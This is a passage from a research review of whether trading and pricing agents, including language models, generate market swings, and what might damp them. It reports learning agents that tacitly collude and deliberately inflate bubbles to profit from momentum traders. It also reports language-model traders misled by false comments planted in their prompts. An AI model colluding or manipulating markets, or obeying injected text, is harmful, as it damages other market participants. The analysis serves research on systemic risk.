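Even the least accurate model stayed far closer to the fundamental price than people did. Grok-2 still produced a small bubble and crash, while the price in the GPT-3.5 markets rose steadily without crashing.

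Saxena and colleagues cite two other 2025 studies with similar results. Muntoni found that older models formed fewer bubbles than people, and Wang, Xu and Zhang found that newer reasoning models behaved as fundamentalists. Saxena and colleagues argue that these studies left out the bubble-forming models in between, because the older models were too weak to project a steep trend and the newer ones were strong enough to calculate the fundamental price.

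This explanation only partly fits the results of Henning and colleagues. If weak models produced stable prices because they could not extrapolate, GPT-3.5's prices should have been among the most stable of the six, but they moved furthest from 14. Prices stayed close to 14 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which were older than most of the models that produced bubbles in the study by Saxena and colleagues.

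The rewards probably matter too. In the trading market, anyone who pays 30 for a share and keeps it receives only 14 at the end, so an agent that trusts the fundamental price can profit by selling to those who don't. In the forecasting market, an agent that trusts the fundamental price earns nothing during a bubble and would do better to join it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because people formed bubbles in both markets, but a model that has worked out the fundamental price has more reason to act on it in the trading market.

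Real traders can profit from either approach, depending on how long they can wait for the price to return. They can also run out of money, unlike the agents in the forecasting market, who never trade. Hommes and colleagues cite a study in which large bubbles also arose when people earned money from trading decisions, so human bubbles are not just an artifact of the forecasting design. Saxena and colleagues did not run a similar check with language models.

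The studies also define bubbles differently. By Saxena and colleagues' criterion, a bubble in the trading market would require a price above 70 for three periods. The deviations in the table are far too small for that, so the bubble that Henning and colleagues saw with Grok-2 would have counted as a calm market in the other study.

The two studies agree more closely on mixed populations. Henning and colleagues ran three markets, each with four agents from each of the six models. Prices stayed near the fundamental value in two markets and formed a noticeable bubble in the third, though its peak was lower than in typical human markets. Three runs are too few to estimate how often bubbles form, but they show that the same mixture can produce different outcomes.

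*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested language models in double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both post offers. The models' markets converged less well than human markets on the competitive price, at which supply equals demand. Calm asset prices therefore do not mean that language models are generally better at making markets work.

### When agents agree on the wrong price

A market can also become unstable because its agents respond alike, even if none of them changes strategy. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) divides each agent's trading into a *corrective* part, which is proportional to the gap between the fundamental price and the market price, and a *non-corrective* part, which is everything else. As in the minority game, correlated choices do not cancel out. If the non-corrective part has variance σ² for each agent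 and an average correlation of ρ between agents, the variance of its average across agents is at least ρ × σ², however many agents there are.

Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and compared the non-corrective parts of their answers. These parts were more correlated between models that scored higher on two general benchmarks. Sharing a developer made no significant difference. The shared variance was 0.010, out of a total of 0.021 for a single model, which implies an average correlation of nearly 0.5.

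This does not yet show that more capable models are riskier. The seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest. A more capable model may also answer more consistently, which would raise ρ but lower σ², and the risk depends on their product. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that both can change, but they report one overall value of the product and do not show that it rises with capability. The non-corrective part also includes sensible reactions to other information, such as analysts' views, so some of the correlation may come from several models responding correctly to the same evidence.

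They then simulated a market in which language models traded alongside *noise traders*, who buy and sell at random. The fundamental price jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. With accurate information, the market price followed these changes more closely as language models replaced noise traders. When only language models traded, the average error was smallest for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite (1.33), followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.69) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2.10). Gemini did best because it traded most aggressively, buying about 1.5 shares for each dollar of underpricing, compared with 1.15 for Sonnet.

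Correcting mispricing aggressively helps only up to a point. In this market, the price moves each round by δ times the average net purchase, and δ is higher when the market is thinner. If each agent buys λ shares per dollar of underpricing, the gap between price and value is multiplied by 1 − δλ each round. The price overshoots when δλ exceeds 1, and the swings grow when it exceeds 2. Ignoring limits on cash and shares, the swings would start to grow above a δ of 1.32 with Gemini and 1.74 with Sonnet. Gemini, which corrected prices best, could therefore be the first to destabilise a thinner market.

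In the last experiment, every agent received eight comments per round that falsely claimed the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high and told the agents to trade on the lower figure. Every trade had moved the price towards its fundamental value when the comments were neutral, but with the false comments only 68% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's trades did so, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's. When only language models traded, the average price error was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone.

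The most capable of the three models made the largest share of trades in the wrong direction, which fits the paper's title. But three models and three runs per condition are too few to establish a trend, and agents that obey an explicit instruction in their prompt are not necessarily reasoning badly. The false comments are also an outside shock, so this experiment shows Ross and colleagues' agents amplifying bad information together, whereas the bubbles in the forecasting market needed no information.

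Higher volatility is not always a fault in such a market. Volatility rose with the share of language models even when the comments were neutral and prices were more accurate. A price that follows a jump in fundamental value from 100 to 120 has to move more than one that does not.

### Speculators that plan ahead

AI traders can also destabilise a market by following a settled plan. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) summarises simulations that Goldstein, Winston Dou and Yan Ji ran with *Q-learning*, a form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning agent keeps a table of the expected payoff for each action in each situation. It updates one entry after every trade, and over time it explores less and relies more on the table.

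In the first set of simulations, agents with private information about a share reacted only to past payoffs. Competing speculators would normally trade heavily on such information and reduce each other's profits. Without communicating, these agents often learned to trade less, which raised their joint profits. When there was little noise in the market, they sustained this restraint with a *price trigger*. If the price passed a threshold, which suggested that somebody had traded too much, they all traded aggressively and profits fell. When noise was high, they held back because a few bad results had taught them to avoid aggressive trading. In both cases, prices contained less information and the market became less liquid.

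In the second set, the agents had a planning module that let them anticipate how a trade would affect later opportunities. The market also contained momentum traders, who buy when the price has been rising. After good news about the share, the planning agents bought together and pushed the price above the share's new fundamental value. Momentum traders then bought too, and the planning agents sold to them before the price came back down.

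*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) explains why such a scheme is hard to sustain. Once the bubble is large, each speculator wants to sell before the others do. If someone spoils the bubble before it becomes large, the others have little means of punishing them. The agents nevertheless learned a combination of price triggers that kept them coordinated. They settled on these destabilising strategies when momentum trading was strong.

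This mechanism does not depend on fast switching. The momentum traders follow a fixed rule, and the speculators can keep exploiting them after their own learning has settled, so lowering β would not remove the swings. Contrary to Friedman's argument, the informed traders here make more money by joining the movement first and betting against it later.

Gemini-3-Flash did something partly similar when it anticipated the Qwen agents and earned more than they did. But it earned points only for accurate forecasts and had no shares to sell, so its higher earnings don't show that it was trying to create a bubble.

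Goldstein argues that such simulations are credible guides to real markets because AI agents, unlike people, cannot tell a laboratory from the real world. That is reasonable for an agent that consists of a table of payoffs, but less convincing for language models, several of which recognised the experiment that Saxena and colleagues had copied. Even for Q-learning agents, the result depends on having only a few informed speculators and enough momentum traders to exploit. The swings are also not strictly endogenous, because they began with real news that the agents amplified.

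## Is there evidence of it in real automated markets?

Automated markets generate some of their own volatility, but there is little direct evidence that strategy switching causes it. Many price moves have no matching news, and one price change often sets off others. In the two best-documented crises, though, forced selling and vanishing liquidity can explain the losses even if no trader changed strategy. The clearest cycles are produced by simple rules in the pricing software of online shops. AI agents that trade on their own are so new that there is little data on them.

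### Price moves without news

The simplest test is to check whether sudden price moves coincide with news. Joulin, Lefevre and colleagues did this in *Stock price jumps* (2008) for about 160 US stocks over 149 trading days. They counted a one-minute move as a jump if it was more than four times the recent average. Each stock jumped seven or eight times a day, but the Dow Jones feed carried news about the company only once every three days. If returns followed a bell curve with steady volatility, a stock would jump about once every two days. Even with the threshold doubled, each stock jumped once every day and a half.

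Later studies matched similarly few jumps to news. Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2021), in *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes*, grouped the jumps of 300 New York stocks into 106,680 clusters and could match only 1,073 of them, or 1%, to news. *Riding Wavelets* (2024) matched about 4.3% of jumps to news within three minutes. *So Many Jumps, So Few News* reports that most relevant news does quickly cause a jump, even though the vast majority of jumps have no public news to explain them.

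The lowest figures understate the role of news. Marcaccioli and colleagues left out jumps that hit more than 30 stocks at once because economic news probably caused many of them. Companies also publish most of their major news outside trading hours, and a feed of company headlines misses events such as an oil announcement that moves a whole sector. *Jumps, News, and Subsequent Return Dynamics* (Xiao, Yin and Zhao, 2020) linked 43% of jumps in funds that track the broad US market to macroeconomic news.

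Other researchers look at all price movements instead of only jumps. *What Moves Markets?* (Kerssenfischer and Schmeling, 2022) attributed about 50% of US and euro-area bond and stock price movements to news. The published version (2024) lowered the figure to at most 35%.

Some price moves without matching news behave as if trading itself caused them, although a given move could still reflect news that the researchers missed or information that only a few traders had. Marcaccioli and colleagues found that volatility rises abruptly after news, whereas it builds up gradually before a jump without news and then fades more slowly. In the data of Joulin and colleagues, the extra volatility faded in proportion to 1/time after news jumps and 1/√time after jumps without news. After 100 minutes, it would be down to 1% of its one-minute level after a news jump and 10% after a jump without news. Xiao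 and colleagues also found that jumps without news tend to reverse, as they would if there had been a brief shortage of buyers or sellers.

Joulin and colleagues suspect that shortages of standing orders cause large price moves. At any moment, the standing orders to buy or sell a share amount to only about 1/100,000 to 1/10,000 of the company's market value. When the firms that post these orders become uncertain, they cancel them, and a small imbalance between buying and selling can then move the price a long way. This explanation does not require anyone to adopt a new strategy.

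### How many price changes trigger others?

A second method estimates how often one price change leads to another. The *Hawkes process*, first used to study earthquakes and their aftershocks, assumes that

rate of price changes = μ + sum over past changes of φ(time since that change)

Here μ is the background rate, which represents price changes caused by outside events, and φ is the temporary increase in the rate after each price change. The total area under φ is the *branching ratio*, n, the average number of further changes that one change directly triggers. Those changes trigger others in turn, so one outside event eventually leads to an average of n + n² + n³ + … = n/(1 − n) more. At n = 0.8 that is four, so 80% of all price changes are responses to earlier ones.

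The branching ratio, n, measures how much a market amplifies outside events. When n is below 1, activity would die out if outside events stopped, so the resulting volatility is not strictly endogenous. At exactly n = 1, activity can continue without outside events, which is why researchers have argued over estimates close to 1. Most of the estimates below are for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index.

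| Study | Data | Length of each window | Estimate of n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filimonov and Sornette (2012) | E-mini, 1998–2010 | 10 to 30 minutes | 0.3, rising to over 0.7 |
| Hardiman and colleagues (2013) | E-mini, 1998–2011 | Two months | About 1 throughout |
| Wehrli and Sornette (2022) | E-mini, 2019 | One day | About 0.8 |
| Wehrli and Sornette (2022) | Euro–dollar exchange rate, 2016 | One day | About 0.6 |

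Filimonov and Sornette, in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, linked the increase in their estimates of reflexivity to automated trading. Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud, in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, replied that short measurement windows had created the increase. They argued that traders had begun to react faster, so more of their reactions fell within half an hour, even though the total number had not changed. In their fitted model, the rate of reactions to an event, φ, fades roughly in proportion to 1/time^1.15. If reactions begin after one second, about 68% of them arrive within 30 minutes. If they begin after a hundredth of a second, about 84% do. Both teams therefore agree that feedback within half an hour increased.

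Long windows can also mislead because they mix busy and quiet periods, and in a busy period one price change soon follows another even if neither causes the other. Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, showed that when independent events arrive at a rate that shifts between levels, the fitted n can be close to 1 even though its true value is 0. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, conceded that their conclusion of n = 1 holds only if the Hawkes process describes markets exactly.

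Estimates of n very close to 1 are probably an artefact. Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019), in *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, let the background rate vary over time and strongly rejected n = 1. Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette (2021), in *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates*, found that a constant background rate adds little to the estimate in windows of up to two hours, but as much as 0.3 in windows of several days. However, if traders gradually moved to a new strategy over an afternoon and trading became busier, a method with a varying background rate could mistakenly attribute the increase to outside events.

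In *The excess volatility puzzle explained by financial noise amplification from endogenous feedbacks*, Wehrli and Sornette conclude that feedback makes the E-mini about five times as volatile as outside events justify. They note that this is close to Robert Shiller's 1981 finding that share prices were five to thirteen times too volatile. But in their model, the factor of 1/(1 − n) = 5 applies to the variance, while Shiller compared standard deviations. The standard deviation rises by a factor of only √5, or about 2.2, so the two results agree less closely than Wehrli and Sornette suggest.

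A high branching ratio does not identify the cause of the feedback. A fund that splits one large order into hundreds of small ones creates a series of related price changes while following a single plan. Filimonov and Sornette list this practice, alongside herding, as a source of feedback.

*Revisiting the excess volatility puzzle through the lens of the Chiarella model* fitted a model of demand from fundamentalists and trend followers to the prices of many assets, and found that trend following was strongest in indices. This is evidence of feedback, but the paper estimated only one trend-following strength for each asset, so it does not show whether traders switch between the two strategies.

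### Why chaos is hard to find in prices

A branching ratio cannot reveal chaos, because the Hawkes process is random. The best-known statistical check is the BDS test, which William Brock developed with W. Davis Dechert and José Scheinkman. It counts how often two returns lie within a chosen distance of each other. If 20% of pairs do and returns are independent, a run of two consecutive returns will match another such run 4% of the time, and a run of three will match 0.8% of the time. More frequent matches show that returns depend on earlier returns.

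Both chaos and ordinary volatility clustering would produce extra matches. In *Chaos and Nonlinear Dynamics* (1991), David Hsieh found that US stock returns were not independent and concluded that changing volatility explained this better than chaos did.

A more direct test estimates the Lyapunov exponent by finding two dates when the market was in nearly the same state and measuring how quickly its later paths separated. Noise hides the early separation. If the gap grows exponentially at 0.4 per day, as in the earlier example of chaotic traffic, and noise is 1% of the full range of prices, the gap grows from the size of the noise to the full range in only about 12 days. With noise of 10%, it takes about six days.

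Finding nearly identical states also takes a lot of data. If the state consists of five variables, matching each to within a tenth of its range requires roughly 100,000 observations. A century of daily prices provides about 25,000, and the market's rules and participants change greatly over that time. Prices recorded every second provide more observations but contain more noise from the mechanics of trading.

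Even a good estimate might not show what the market would do without shocks. In the cobweb market with an infinite β, only tiny shocks kept the bursts going. In the four-type share market, Hommes's forecasts quickly lost the ability to detect chaos once small shocks were added, so failure to find chaos in real prices is weak evidence that it is absent.

### The quantitative funds of August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, several successful hedge funds that chose shares by computer suffered unusually large losses. They held some shares and sold others short, so that moves in the whole market would largely cancel out. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' accounts. Instead, they simulated a simple strategy that bought shares that had done badly the previous day and shorted those that had done well:

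| Date | Return without extra borrowing | Return on capital at 8-to-1 leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | −1.16% | −4.6% |
| 8 August | −2.83% | −11.3% |
| 9 August | −2.86% | −11.4% |
| 10 August | +5.92% | +23.7% |

At leverage of 8 to 1, a fund holds $4 of shares and shorts another $4 for every $1 of its own capital. The S&P 500 rose on each of the first three days of that week, so a general fall in the market did not start the losses.

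Khandani and Lo suggest that a large fund or a bank's trading desk closed its positions quickly, possibly to meet a *margin call*, a lender's demand for more collateral. This pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds held and pushed up the prices of those they had shorted. Those funds lost money and had to reduce their positions too. The rebound on Friday fits this account, because prices should recover once forced selling stops.

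In a second paper in 2011, they used transaction records to find that the main sell-off ran from the market's opening on 6 August until about 1 p.m. They also found a 45-minute episode on 1 August and signs that market makers, who stand ready to buy and sell, began withdrawing money on 8 August.

The funds resembled strategy switchers in that they left a strategy after it had lost money. But traders in Brock and Hommes's models leave a rule because another has earned more, while a fund that receives a margin call must sell even if its manager still expects the strategy to recover. At 8-to-1 leverage, a fund that kept the simulated strategy through all four days would have lost about 7% of its capital, while one that sold out on Thursday evening would have lost about 25%. We cannot tell from simulated returns which managers changed their minds and which were forced to sell, and similar positions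 and borrowed money are enough to explain the sequence.

Switching may have mattered more in the years before the crisis. The simulated strategy's average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, as it would if success had attracted more money. Khandani and Lo argue that funds then borrowed more to keep up their returns, which left them vulnerable. The fall in returns does not prove crowding, because US exchanges began quoting prices in cents instead of fractions of a dollar in 2001, which narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices and removed some of the strategy's apparent profit.

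### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The Flash Crash was much faster, and researchers could examine the accounts of individual traders. The main US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, published the sequence later that year in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*:

| Time (p.m.) | Event in the E-mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A large investor starts selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings |
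| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had been buying, sell about 2,000 contracts, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | They trade more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but buy only about 200 more than they sell |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses trading for five seconds, after which the price begins to recover |

The price fell by more than 5% between 2:41 and the pause. By then, standing orders to buy had dropped to about $58 million, less than 1% of their level that morning.

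The investor's selling program followed a fixed rule that made the fall worse. It aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. When high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth, volume rose and the program sold faster. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes.

The fall then spread to individual shares. Many firms' automated systems paused after the sharp price moves, and some firms stopped trading altogether. With few serious offers left, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier, including some at a cent a share and others at $100,000.

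*The Flash Crash*, by Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle and colleagues (2017), used data that linked every E-mini trade to an account. It identified 16 high-frequency traders among more than 15,000 accounts and compared their behaviour with that of the previous three days. Their trading pattern did not change as the price fell. They bought at first and sold later, which was consistent with their usual practice of keeping their holdings small. This is the most direct evidence from either crisis, and it counts against a change of strategy by the market's fastest traders.

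Firms that withdrew from the market switched strategies, if staying out counts as a strategy. But they were responding to extreme prices and doubts about their data, not to higher profits elsewhere. Their withdrawal can explain why individual shares fell so far, but not why the E-mini began to fall.

Wehrli and Sornette estimated that the branching ratio, the average number of price changes that each one directly triggers, rose to nearly 1 during the crash. At the lowest point, 80% to 90% of price changes triggered at least one other, and their method classified almost all of the volatility as endogenous. Yet regulators had identified a large outside order, and the fastest traders had traded in their usual pattern. The method can therefore classify volatility as almost fully endogenous without any strategy switching.

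### Pricing software that undercuts and resets

Online shops offer a cleaner test than financial markets because a product's cost may stay the same for weeks while its price changes many times. In *Shopbots and Pricebots* (1999), Amy Greenwald and Jeffrey Kephart simulated sellers that let software set their prices. When each program chose the most profitable price assuming its rivals would not respond, the sellers fell into repeated price wars.

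A version with two sellers shows why. Suppose a product costs each seller $10, and no buyer will pay more than $20. Half of the buyers compare prices, and the rest pick a seller at random, so the cheaper seller serves 75% of buyers and the other serves 25%. A seller who slightly undercuts a rival's price p earns about 0.75 × (p − 10) per buyer in the market. A seller who instead charges $20 and gives up the buyers who compare prices earns 0.25 × 10, or $2.50.

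Undercutting is better until the price reaches $13.33. One seller then returns to $20, the other charges slightly less, and the decline begins again. Economists call this an *Edgeworth cycle*. If a share w of buyers compare prices, the lowest price is

cost + (highest price − cost) × (1 − w) / (1 + w)

If 90% of buyers compare prices, it falls to $10.53. Easier comparison therefore lowers prices on average but makes the swings wider.

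These sellers behave like commuters who always take yesterday's faster road, and their cycle needs no news and no change in cost.

Faster reactions shorten this cycle without changing the limits the price moves between. If sellers cut the price by 10 cents at a time, one decline takes about 67 cuts. That takes more than two months at one cut a day and less than three days at one cut an hour.

Sellers have less reason to undercut each other if they look ahead. When both charge $20, each earns $5 per buyer in the market. A 10-cent cut raises one seller's earnings to about $7.40, but only until the other responds. If that takes a minute, the cut gains almost nothing and may start a costly price war. Tesauro and Kephart (2002), in *Pricing in Agent Economies Using Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, found that sellers that learned to look ahead could reduce or eliminate price wars and earn higher profits.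 In Klein's simulations (2021, *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*), sellers often settled on a constant high price when they had only a few prices to choose from, but increasingly settled into cycles at high prices when they had more.

Similar cycles occur in real markets. In *Algorithmic Pricing Facilitates Tacit Collusion*, Leon Musolff (2022) found that some Amazon sellers set automatic pricing software to undercut rivals and then regularly raise the price again, typically at night, which encourages rivals to raise theirs. In *Strategic Bidder Behavior in Sponsored Search Auctions*, Benjamin Edelman and Michael Ostrovsky (2007) found the reverse pattern in early internet advertising. Advertisers outbid each other in small steps until one dropped its bid sharply and the climb began again.

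Automatic pricing can also push prices steadily upward, without any cycle, even when no seller changes its pricing rule. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two Amazon sellers were asking more than $1 million for a textbook about flies. Each day, one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the second seller's, and the second then set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Together, these rules raised both prices by about 27% a day, until one reached $23,698,655.93.

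A difference in speed between sellers can matter as much as speed itself. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, tracked the prices of allergy medicines at five online retailers. Some could change prices hourly, while others changed them daily or weekly. The faster retailers reacted to the slower ones and charged less. In Brown and MacKay's model, a slow seller has little reason to cut its price because it expects a fast one to undercut it immediately. Prices therefore end up higher, and they stay different between sellers instead of cycling.

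Faster reactions can therefore make prices change more often when sellers are short-sighted and keep them steadier when sellers look ahead. The field studies do not isolate the effect of speed, because sellers who adopt faster software usually adopt new pricing rules at the same time.

### How far do AI agents trade on their own?

Computer programs have handled much of share trading for years. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) cites estimates of 60% to 80% of trading volume, based on studies from 2011 and 2014. These figures don't measure how often AI agents decide what to trade, because they include programs that only carry out a person's order, like the one that sold E-mini contracts in 2010.

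Professional traders think that agents with this much freedom are still some way off, citing the risk of agents going rogue and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, November 2026). Traders have an interest in believing that software can't replace them, but other industry reports also describe limited autonomy. In *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading*, Lyudvig (2026) interviewed the deputy investment chief of the asset manager Acadian about AI-driven execution with human oversight.

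Agents are more common in the software that surrounds trading. Graham (2026), in *Agents are invading. Will it stick?*, describes agentic features as increasingly common in capital-markets workflow tools. How much they are actually used is hard to establish. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise caution about claims of AI adoption because there is no clear definition of it or way to measure the return on investment.

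Small investors have more direct access to trading agents. Ang (2026) reports in *Who's trading your crypto?* that the brokerage Robinhood introduced agents powered by OpenAI and Anthropic models in September 2026. By late that month, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for these agents, about 0.5% of Robinhood's roughly 29 million users. The cryptocurrency exchanges OKX, Binance and Bybit have added similar features. Alex Svanevik, who runs the data company Nansen, predicted that trading through agents would be the norm by 2028 but said the turning point had not yet come.

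The number of accounts does not show how much money the agents control or how often they trade without approval. Even a small share of customers could move the price of a thinly traded asset if their agents responded the same way. This is a reasonable concern because Robinhood's agents run on models from only two companies, but no evidence from live trading has confirmed it yet.

Research on trading agents does little to fill this gap. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 185 studies up to the end of September 2026. Of the 80 that tested a system's trades in historical data, a simulation or a live market, only 47 reported transaction costs. Tests on historical data also leave out any effect of the agents' switching on prices.

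### What data would identify switching?

Meng and Chen tried to detect AI-driven herding in the quarterly share holdings that 10,957 US investment managers reported between 2013 and 2024. They reasoned that if AI-using managers share the same signals, their returns should stay equally close together in calm and stressful periods. If leverage drives a crisis instead, returns should spread out as managers sell at different speeds. Under stress, the spread was 1.08 times as large among AI-using managers, not a statistically significant change, and 1.41 times as large among other managers.

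Meng and Chen say this fits their theory of shared signals, but they acknowledge that quarterly data and the small number of crises limit the test. The reports can also miss changes in strategy. They omit short positions, and a manager could have left a strategy on 9 August 2007 and returned the following week without the change appearing in any quarterly report. The reports also do not record whether an AI system made a decision.

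Better evidence would require three sets of records from the same market:

1. The amount of money following each strategy, account by account and over time. Prices alone cannot provide this, as Brock and colleagues proved for the cobweb market. Kirilenko and colleagues' trading records show that account-level analysis is possible. For AI agents, the records should also include the model, its instructions and its memory settings.

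2. The response of those amounts to past returns. This would give an estimate of β for the market itself. Researchers would also need to know about margin calls, risk limits and customer withdrawals, so that they could separate a choice to switch from a forced sale. They would have to account for news as well, since it can raise a strategy's return and attract money to it at the same time.

3. The effect of that response on prices and on the strategy's next return. The best evidence would come from switches that had nothing to do with the market, such as those that follow a software update or an outage at one AI provider. Suppose an extra return of 1% attracts money to a strategy, and this inflow raises its next return by 0.3%. Each round is then smaller than the last, and the movement fades. If the inflow instead changed the next return by more than 1% in either direction, the movement would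 grow, as a bubble if the change was positive and as widening swings if it was negative.

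## What would damp the swings, and at what cost?

Staggering agents' decisions can stop the swings that arise when everyone reacts to the same signal. It helps much less when the instability comes from agents giving up a costly strategy that keeps the market steady. Taxes and rewards can change which strategies agents choose, but they can also move the instability to another market or stop working once the market is calm. A detailed simulation of AI agents that manage people's savings suggests that varying and slowing their automatic selling would help more than spreading clients across different language models. Many of these remedies also make agents slower to respond when conditions really change.

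### Letting fewer agents move at once

The effect of staggering is easy to calculate for the two identical roads in Ezaki and colleagues' commuting experiment. An extra percentage point of traffic makes one road 1.6 minutes slower than the other. If each agent follows the logit rule using only yesterday's travel times, with β at 0.10 per minute, that 1-point surplus becomes a shortage of about 4 points the next day. The swings then grow until nearly every agent changes roads daily.

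Now suppose that a random fraction φ of agents revise their choice each day and the rest keep their road. If k is the strength of the response (4 in this case), a small deviation z from an even split becomes

(1 − φ) × z − φ × k × z = [1 − φ × (1 + k)] × z

The swings die out if φ is below 2/(1 + k), which is 40% here. With half of the agents revising, the traffic settles into a two-day cycle between 63% and 37%. The lower φ is, the higher β can be before the even split becomes unstable:

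| Share revising each day | Critical β (per minute) | Days until 90% have had a chance to revise |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.025 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.075 | 4 |
| 20% | 0.225 | 11 |
| 10% | 0.475 | 22 |

Slower revision delays the response to real changes, as the last column shows. If one road closed and only 10% of agents revised each day, about a third of its users would still be heading for it after ten days. Slower revision also does not always make traffic steadier. At β = 0.10, a daily revision rate of 20% removes a small imbalance in one day, while a rate of 10% leaves half of it.

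Staggering also helps in the share market with optimists, pessimists and fundamentalists. The critical β there is 37.5/φ, where φ is the fraction of traders who revise each period, so it doubles from 37.5 to 75 when half of them revise rather than all.

Staggering does not change the critical β in the cobweb market, because small price changes hardly affect how many producers buy the perfect forecast. It can even make the bursts worse. If only half the producers can revise in each period at β = 5, fewer buy the forecast in time, and the first burst reaches 1.47 instead of 1.22. The next burst arrives in period 10 instead of period 13.

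Another approach is *inertia*, in which everyone can revise but each agent tends to repeat its last choice. The Qwen agents that could exchange messages changed action only 11% of the time. Inertia of that strength would raise the critical β on the two roads from 0.025 to about 0.115, so the even split would be stable at β = 0.10. But this protects only against small imbalances. If more than about 57% of agents are on one road, the difference in travel time outweighs their inertia, and nearly all of them end up changing roads every day. A random split of 50 agents exceeds that limit about a third of the time. Staggering avoids this problem because it limits how many agents can move, however large the difference in travel time.

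Changing how agents learn is a less dependable way to damp the swings. Adaptive learning rates can settle at their highest value, and forgetting old payoffs can replace chaos with a large, regular cycle.

### Giving each agent its own random number

Private randomness can make identical agents act differently without slowing them down. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested this with language-model agents choosing between two servers. Nine agents each had one job left and one round to submit it. Server A could complete six jobs and server B two. All the agents saw the same record showing that A was working again after being down, but they could not see each other's choices.

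If all nine choose A, six jobs are completed and B stays idle. Agents that choose independently can complete 7.4 jobs on average at best, by picking A 74% of the time. Some agents also saw a random number, with no instructions on how to use it:

| Average jobs completed, out of a possible 8 | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
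| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Giving each agent a different number helped Sol and Gemini considerably. In a separate test, Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7 but chose it in 44 of 66 decisions when the number was higher. Giving all agents the same number made things worse for Sol because the shared number sometimes sent most of the group to the smaller server. Luna and Haiku ignored the numbers almost entirely. In the minority-game pilot, private numbers made agents less alike but did not restore the stronger model's advantage.

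An explicit rule can work better, but an incomplete one can make results worse. Ezaki and colleagues told agents with numbers below 0.22 to use B and let the others choose freely. Haiku's groups improved from 6.00 jobs to 7.33, while Luna's fell from 6.25 to 5.25 because many of the others also chose B. When the rule also sent everyone else to A, Haiku and Sol followed it exactly and completed 7.46 jobs. Writing such a rule requires knowing the capacities and the number of agents. The threshold of 0.22 is close to 2/9, B's capacity divided by the number of jobs, so it would be wrong if either changed.

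### Rewarding a diverse population

The reward scheme in *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (Hogg and Huberman, 1991) suppresses chaos by turning a nearly uniform population into a mixed one, without needing a central controller to choose the mixture.

A simple example shows how this can work. Suppose agents avoid whichever road a report shows as crowded. Most of them read yesterday's report, but a share p read the report from the day before. The deviation from an even split is then

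zₜ = −k × [(1 − p) × zₜ₋₁ + p × zₜ₋₂]

When traffic alternates daily, the older report matches today's traffic better than yesterday's report does. Agents who use the older report do well and others switch to it, so p, the share of agents using it, rises. The alternation dies out once p exceeds (k − 1)/(2k), but if p rises above 1/k, a slower swing replaces it. At k = 2, traffic is steady only if between 25% and 50% of agents use the older report. At k = 3 or more, no mixture of these two groups keeps traffic steady, and the system needs a wider range of strategies.

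As in Youssefmir and Huberman's simulations, the calm may not last, because nothing holds p in the right range once traffic is steady.

Someone would have to keep paying for a strategy that has no advantage in calm periods. In the cobweb market at β = 5, a subsidy could stabilise the price by lowering the cost of the perfect forecast from 1 to just under 0.16. About 31% of producers would then buy the forecast, so the subsidy would cost about 0.27 per period, averaged over all producers, or a tenth of normal profit.

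### Taxing trades

A transaction tax makes frequent trading less profitable, which should discourage speculators who chase small, short-lived gains. The effect depends on where else they can trade. *The Effectiveness of Keynes–Tobin Transaction Taxes When Heterogeneous Agents Can Trade in Different Markets* (Westerhoff and Dieci, 2006) models two markets in which agents can follow trends or fundamentals in either market, or stay out of both, and switch according to past performance.

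A tax in only one market made that market steadier and the other more volatile, while a tax in both made both steadier. The logit rule explains why. Suppose each of the five options starts with 20% of agents, and a tax in market 1 halves the weight of the two strategies there. Market 1's share falls from 40% to 25% and market 2's rises from 40% to 50%, so two-thirds of the traders who leave market 1 move to market 2 rather than stop speculating. If the same tax applies in both markets, each one's share falls to 33%. A regulator who acts alone can therefore make the other market more volatile, which gives that market's regulator a reason to introduce a tax as well.

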